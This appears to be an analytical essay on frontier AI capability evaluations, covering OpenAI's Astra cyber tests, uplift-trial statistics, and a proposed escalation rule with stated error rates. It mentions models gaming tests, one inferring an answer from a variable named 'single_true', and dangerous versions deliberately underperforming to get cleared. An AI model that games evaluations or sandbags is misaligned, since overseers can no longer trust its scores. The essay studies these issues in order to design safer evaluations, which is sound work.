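The strongest evidence came from expert-led tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

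Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately and had less success with the hardest targets. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the seven in the top category. If those seven were a random sample of such targets, seven failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

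These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding. A successful attack proves that the ability exists even if other testers' attacks fail, since those testers may not have drawn it out. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. OpenAI also had to judge whether successes against a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

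Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Four days after restarting the large training run, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It had strengthened its protections weeks earlier without waiting for proof, as a cautious tester should, but a less careful developer could avoid the halt by delaying its final decision that a model is Critical. A rule that required the halt as soon as the developer could not rule out the Critical level would prevent this.

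### Could a trial tell 1.97 from 2?

Anthropic has had results closer to the threshold. Its expert uplift trials compare the average score of participants who have an AI model's help with that of participants who don't. The threshold is a ratio of 2, meaning that the group with help scores twice as high, and the trials gave 1.82 and then 1.97.

How much these figures mean depends on the size of the groups and on how much people's scores vary. Suppose that each group has ten people and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 30% of their group's average. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of

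√(0.3²/10 + 0.3²/10) = 0.134.

The 95% confidence interval would be about 1.5 to 2.6 for a result of 1.97 and about 1.4 to 2.4 for a result of 1.82. A trial of this size could not distinguish either result from 2, or the two results from each other.

If the true uplift were exactly 2, about half of such trials would give a result below 2, so a rule that clears every model with a result below 2 would miss about half of the models at that threshold. To limit misses to 5%, a rule-out test with ten people in each group could clear a model only if the result was below 1.6. A tester who started from the hypothesis that the uplift is at most 2 would need a result above about 2.5 to reject it at the 5% level. For results between those two figures, including 1.82 and 1.97, the outcome depends on which null hypothesis the tester chose.

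Under the same assumptions, increasing each group to 55 people would be enough for a result of 1.82 to clear the model. A result of 1.97 would need about 2,100 people in each group, or more than 500 if scores varied only half as much. Recruiting that many specialists is unrealistic. The expert baseline for Astra's virology test, for example, had 36 virologists.

A developer that gets 1.97 should therefore treat the model as having reached the threshold, unless other evidence clearly indicates that it is below. The developer could also set an alert threshold well below 2 before the trial.

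### Fixed rules or judgment

Supporters of holistic judgment argue that test scores are poor proxies for danger, and Astra's tests provide several examples. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. On a protein test, the model was supposed to work out how many of five candidates would bind to their target, but some early versions inferred that there was only one because a variable's name included "single_true". An automatic rule would have accepted such scores without checking how the model got them, and it might have counted the first browser attack as a success against fully protected software.

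Fixed cutoffs can also give a false sense of precision. If nobody knows how a score relates to real danger, a strict rule controls how often models cross the cutoff, but not how often dangerous models are released. Anthropic is at least candid about this in refusing to name decisive tests in advance, which also leaves room for evidence that nobody anticipated.

The main argument for fixed rules is that a cutoff has a known error rate only if the tester applies it as planned. Suppose a developer runs four independent tests, each of which is positive for 80% of dangerous models, and flags a model if at least three tests are positive. This rule catches 82% of dangerous models. If staff may discard one positive test as unreliable after seeing the results, but the model still needs three positives, only models that were positive on all four tests are certain to be flagged. The rule can then catch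 as few as 41% of dangerous models, even though each decision to discard a test might sound reasonable on its own.

OpenAI did not use its discretion in this way. It treated Astra as High even though it suspected that two of the three biology tests on which the model exceeded the cutoff were too easy to be informative. But outsiders cannot count on every developer to do the same, because a developer loses time and money when it flags a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

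Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own approach. Developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but independent reviewers also make mistakes. Giving them disguised reports on models with known dangerous abilities could help estimate how often they do, much like the planted failures used to test an auditor.

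Tests go out of date, which is a good reason to replace them between models rather than after seeing a new model's results. OpenAI partly did this with its biology tests for the Critical level. It had been working on replacements for two of them before it began testing Astra, and it reported results from the old tests one last time. A developer that follows this practice can correct a bad cutoff without choosing the correction to suit the model being tested.

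Expert judgment can also supplement a fixed rule if experts can send more models to the next stage but cannot exempt any that the rule sends there. The first stage would then miss no more dangerous models than it would under the rule alone. OpenAI's practice of flagging models when it cannot rule out danger adds caution in a similar way, although its framework doesn't limit judgment to adding caution.

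Developers sometimes have reasons for caution that no single test would capture. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A one-way rule would still allow a company to pause releases for such reasons. It would also send more safe models to expert study, so the developer would need to budget for more studies than the cutoffs alone require.

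## An escalation rule worked out with stated error rates

None of the three companies' rules has a maximum miss rate, but a rule with one can be short. The example below uses invented capability levels and assumes a developer that tests 12 versions a year.

1. Give the version tasks from a fixed set, in random order. A version that can solve 30% or more of such tasks is concerning. Harmless versions solve about 10%.
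2. Start with evidence of 1. Multiply it by 1.286 after each failed task and by 0.333 after each solved one.
3. Clear the version if the evidence reaches 1,200.
4. Escalate it if it is still undecided after 100 tasks.
5. Test an escalated version in a trial with 86 people who have its help and 86 who don't. Clear it if the first group's success rate is less than 9 percentage points above the second's. Otherwise treat it as dangerous.

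The developer should write all this down before testing begins. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that experts should agree on a threshold at the design stage, because disputes do far more damage once the results are in.

### Evidence against 30%

The screen is a rule-out test, so its null hypothesis is that the version is concerning, meaning that it solves at least 30% of tasks. The developer chooses a solve rate of 10% as the alternative. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, the ratio of its probabilities at solve rates of 10% and 30%, and each success multiplies it by 0.1/0.3 = 0.333. The average factor is 0.7 × 1.286 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 1 at a true rate of 30% and below 1 at higher rates, so the evidence is an e-value whenever the developer stops. For a concerning version, the evidence therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever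 reaching 100.

Nineteen straight failures are enough to reach the threshold of 100, since 1.286^19 is about 119. Harmless versions usually take longer, because each solved task cancels more than four failures. On the log scale, a failure adds 0.251 and a success subtracts 1.099, so a harmless version gains an average of 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116 per task. The log of 100 is 4.61, so a harmless version needs about 4.61/0.116, or 40, tasks on average.

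### Twelve versions instead of one

With a 1% limit on the miss rate for each version, the chance of clearing at least one concerning version during the year could reach 11% if all 12 versions were concerning and their results were independent. To hold the whole year to 1%, the developer requires evidence of 1,200 to clear each version, which limits the miss rate to 1 in 1,200 per version. The chance of at least one miss is then at most the sum of the 12 separate limits, or 1%, even if the versions are near copies whose results are correlated.

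| Tasks solved so far | Tasks needed to clear, 1% per version | Tasks needed to clear, 1% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | 24 | 34 |
| 2 | 30 | 39 |
| 5 | 46 | 56 |
| 10 | 73 | 82 |
| 13 | 89 | 99 |

Making the limit 12 times as strict raises the average number of tasks for a harmless version by only about half, from about 40 to 61. The increase is small because a harmless version's evidence typically doubles every six tasks, whatever level it has reached, so the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the evidence required. Making the limit ten times as strict always adds about 20 tasks, whether it goes from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%.

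The yearly limit is reasonable because the developer doesn't know how many of the 12 versions are concerning, and the stricter rule requires only about 250 extra automated task runs a year. The limit might be overcautious if only one version is concerning, since the looser rule would then keep the year's risk at 1%.

The count of 12 has to include every attempt at clearance. If a developer slightly adjusts a version after each failure and tests it again, 50 attempts give it up to a 4% chance of clearing a concerning version by luck. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the developer can give attempt number *k* a limit of 1% divided by *k*(*k* + 1). These limits add up to no more than 1% however many attempts there are. Clearing a harmless version then takes about 46 tasks on the first attempt, 83 on the twelfth and 119 on the hundredth, so the cap of 100 would eventually have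 to rise.

### What the cap does

With the cap in place, about 9% of harmless versions are still undecided after 100 tasks and go to the trial, or about one a year if all 12 versions are harmless. The developer can often stop testing sooner, because a version that has solved 14 tasks can't be cleared within 100 tasks, even if it fails all the rest. A version that solves 30% of tasks reaches that point after about 47 tasks on average.

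The number of trials depends heavily on how capable the harmless versions are.

| True share of tasks solved | Share of versions escalated | Trials a year if all 12 are like this |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1 |
| 15% | 55% | 7 |
| 20% | 91% | 11 |
| 30% | more than 99.9% | 12 |

A wrong guess about the harmless rate causes no extra misses, but it can push testing far over budget. A year of ordinary progress might raise the typical version's solve rate from 10% to 15%, and the developer would then need seven trials instead of one. The developer could raise the cap and bet on a higher rate. Even with the best possible bet, clearing a version takes about 116 tasks on average if it solves 15% of them, and about 275 if it solves 20%. A small gap between the harmless and concerning rates adds far more tasks than a strict error limit does.

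### The uplift trial

For the uplift trial, the developer recruits novices and assigns them at random to work on a harmless stand-in task, either with the internet alone or with the internet and the model. Suppose that 20% succeed without the model, and that the developer would be concerned if the model raised this to 40%. It wants at most a 5% chance of clearing such a model, and at least a 90% chance of clearing one that gives no help. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

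(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 85.6.

The first bracket holds the z-scores for error rates of 5% and 10%. The second is the combined variance from one person in each group, and the denominator is the square of the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, distinguishing 20% from 30% would take 317 people per group. For the original difference, cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% would take only 131 per group.

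The trial is much weaker than the screen. A version that solves 30% of the tasks and doubles novices' success has less than a 0.1% chance of getting past the screen but a 5% chance of getting past the trial. The 1% guarantee for the year therefore covers only the screen.

Published recommendations on error limits for such trials can conflict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, to guard against findings that don't hold up. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and recommends at least 95% power at the 5% level for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", following the first recommendation makes the second harder to meet. At 86 people per group, a one-sided level of 0.005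 cuts the power from 90% to 64%, so more than a third of dangerous models would pass. The conflict mostly disappears in a rule-out trial, where the strict level applies to misses. If the null hypothesis remains "no uplift", 95% power at the 5% level requires 109 people per group.

### How large recent trials have been

Few trials have come close to these numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that evaluators may have to settle for small samples because uplift studies are costly.

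In a November 2026 trial, the AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3, using ten people per group. Participants wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus and did no laboratory work. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the whole difference comes from three people. Beam's one non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores of up to 39%.

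*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Amazon, in which specialists graded attack plans from 527 non-expert teams without knowing who had used a model. But the study covered four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which left 35 to 49 teams per domain that had the model from the start. The paper also reviews an earlier RAND study that had only 15 teams in total.

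Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the closest precedent for the rule's trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, half with AI models and half with only the internet. They had planned for almost the same comparison as the rule's trial, 18.8% against 40.4%, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per group.

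A study at the University of Virginia will be about as large. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a plan to have roughly 150 students write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols using either an AI model or a web search. A contractor will then try out the protocols without knowing which group wrote them.

| Trial | With the model | Comparison group | Chance of detecting 40% against 20% |
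|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 10 | 10 | 13% |
| Gupta and colleagues, per domain | 35–49 | 85–92 | 69–79% |
| UVA School of Data Science (planned) | about 75 | about 75 | 86% |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 | 76 | 87% |
| The rule in this example | 86 | 86 | 90% |

The last column shows what each sample size could support with a yes-or-no outcome and a one-sided 5% test. Some of these trials used graded scores or stricter tests, so their actual power differed.

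Detecting rare successes takes even larger groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people using the model as a reasonable start for spotting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of 100 still has a 37% chance of producing no such case, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 people.

### Why "no significant uplift" is not a clearance

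Four of the 77 novices with AI models completed Hong and colleagues' core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. This is not a significant uplift, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial lost statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. At the rate seen in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading if "large" means a tripling of the odds,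 which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. The result would not support clearing a model under a rule whose level of concern is a doubling.

The rule in this example has the same weakness. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without the model and 13.2% with it, the success rate would double, but the gain would be only 6.6 points, and the 9-point limit would clear the version about 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand whether its concern is a doubling or a gain of 20 points. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power takes about 347 people per group. A pilot can show whether the baseline is that low, as can checking the combined success rate partway through without anyone seeing which group is ahead.

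When few people finish a task, their partial progress also gives information. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further, depending on the task. A developer can use progress through steps like these as its main outcome if it has good reason to think that getting further matters even when nobody finishes.

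Requiring a positive finding to meet extra conditions makes a null result even weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch with the model and again for existing plans revised with it. They chose these conditions to avoid mistaking noise for uplift, and only the radiological domain met them. But if the two comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, a real effect would pass both only 64% of the time. A true effect of exactly 10% of the scale would also be measured below that threshold in about half of all studies, the same problem as in Anthropic's trials near a ratio of 2. The results for the other three domains are therefore not evidence that uplift there is below 10%.

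### What the trial costs

Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an essay by one of its organizers, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, a trial with the rule's 172 participants would cost about $2.1 million. Two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the essay. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. A developer with three escalated versions could test them together against one internet-only group, which would take 344 people instead of the 516 needed for three separate trials.

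Time may be the tighter limit. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's essay proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks, and releasing models in between on benchmark results. The proposal allows a few months of higher risk when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards afterward, which is impossible once people can download the model. Under the rule in this example, a developer holds an escalated version until the trial result comes in, so one that produces a new version every month would have at least two more by then.

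### Tasks that come in families

The screen, like Wald's test, assumes that task results are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 tasks are 20 families of five variations on a theme, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for judges with correlated errors, the five tasks in a family carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67 independent tasks, so the full set of 100 is equivalent to about 33 independent tasks.

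The guarantee fails if the developer ignores this correlation. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when half of the families behave like a single task, which a version solves in all five variations or in none, and the other families each consist of five independent tasks. If the developer runs the families one after another and checks the evidence after each, the evidence for clearing a version that solves 30% of tasks reaches 1,200 about 5% of the time. That miss rate is about 60 times the promised limit of 0.083%. Six families in a row with no success are enough to clear the version, and this happens by chance far more often than 30 failures in a row on independent tasks.

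The remedy is again to run one task per family. But 20 families would give the developer only 20 results, and it needs 29 failures to clear a version. Every version would therefore go to the trial unless the developer wrote more families.

Human studies have the same problem when each person answers many questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 others typically did one longer task each. If ten people gave 100 answers each, and answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 answers would give about as much information as 92 independent ones.

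### Dangerous versions that score below 30%

So far the guarantee has covered versions that solve at least 30% of the tasks. The developer cares about dangerous versions, and the two groups differ. A dangerous version may solve fewer than 30% of the tasks because they are a poor proxy for the real threat, because the testers did not find everything it can do, or because it deliberately underperformed.

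If a share *h* of dangerous versions scores below 30%, and the screen clears a fraction *c* of those, its miss rate for dangerous versions is at most

*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × 1/1,200.

Let *h* be 10%, and let these versions score about as low as harmless ones. The screen then clears 91% of them within 100 tasks, so the miss rate is about 9%. Removing the cap and running more tasks raises *c* to 100% and the miss rate to 10%, because the extra tasks only add evidence for a misleadingly low score. Demanding stronger evidence shrinks only the second term, which is already below 0.1%, so no sample size gets the miss rate below about 10%.

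Benchmarks can also overstate risk. According to the METR essay, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but models of that generation gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. The trial can correct false alarms of this kind, but it can't correct a low score for a dangerous version, because a low score doesn't lead to a trial.

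Weak use of a model can make a trial misleading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. In the cloning task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with requesting the right ones. Many had requested the right DNA fragments along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a last attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Hands-on skill was therefore a smaller barrier than the headline result suggested, and bad advice from the models was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the null result from 2025 is weak evidence about a version tested today.

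Nobody can yet say what *h* is for a real set of tasks, or even where the 30% line should be. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm and concluded that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a number. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between benchmark scores and an estimate of real risk. He also leads the Virginia study, which should provide some direct data on how well benchmark scores predict what people can do.

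### Which repair to pay for first

With both flaws, the chain of screen and trial misses many more dangerous versions than its stated limits allow. Suppose the screen always clears the hidden 10% of dangerous versions, wrongly clears 5% of the other dangerous versions because of the task families, and sends the remainder to a trial that misses 5% of them. The chain then misses 10% + 4.5% + 4.3%, or about 19%, of dangerous versions.

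The first repair is to write new tasks. A virology benchmark with 322 questions cost an estimated $0.4 million, or about $1,200 per question. At that price, 80 new task families would have a one-time cost of about $100,000 and would cut the chain's miss rate from 19% to 14.6%. Multi-step tasks would cost more, but even at several times the price, writing new tasks would still be the best value among the available repairs.

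The other repairs start from 14.6%. The cost of better elicitation (specialist work to draw out a version's full ability) is a guess. The cost of extra participants is based on the average of $12,400 per person.

| Next repair | Miss rate afterward | Rough cost | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require evidence of 12,000 instead of 1,200 | 14.5% | More tasks and more trials of harmless versions | Almost none |
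| Add one randomly chosen cleared version to the trial | 13.7% | $1.1 million | 0.1 |
| Enlarge the trial to 131 people per group | 11.0% | $1.1 million | 0.3 |
| Halve the hidden share through better elicitation | 9.8% | $0.5 million | 0.9 |

Elicitation is better value than the larger trial unless it costs more than about $1.5 million. But if most of a trial's cost is fixed, each extra participant may cost well under the average. At a third of the average, the two repairs are about equally good value.

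Elicitation also helps when it only partly succeeds. If better prompts or tools raise a dangerous version's score from 10% to 20%, the score is still well below the level of concern, but the version's chance of being cleared falls from 91% to 9%.

Adding randomly chosen cleared versions to the trial looks inefficient by this measure, but it is the only repair in the table that gives the developer any data on the hidden share. Like any audit of cleared versions, it finds only the dangers that the trial can detect.
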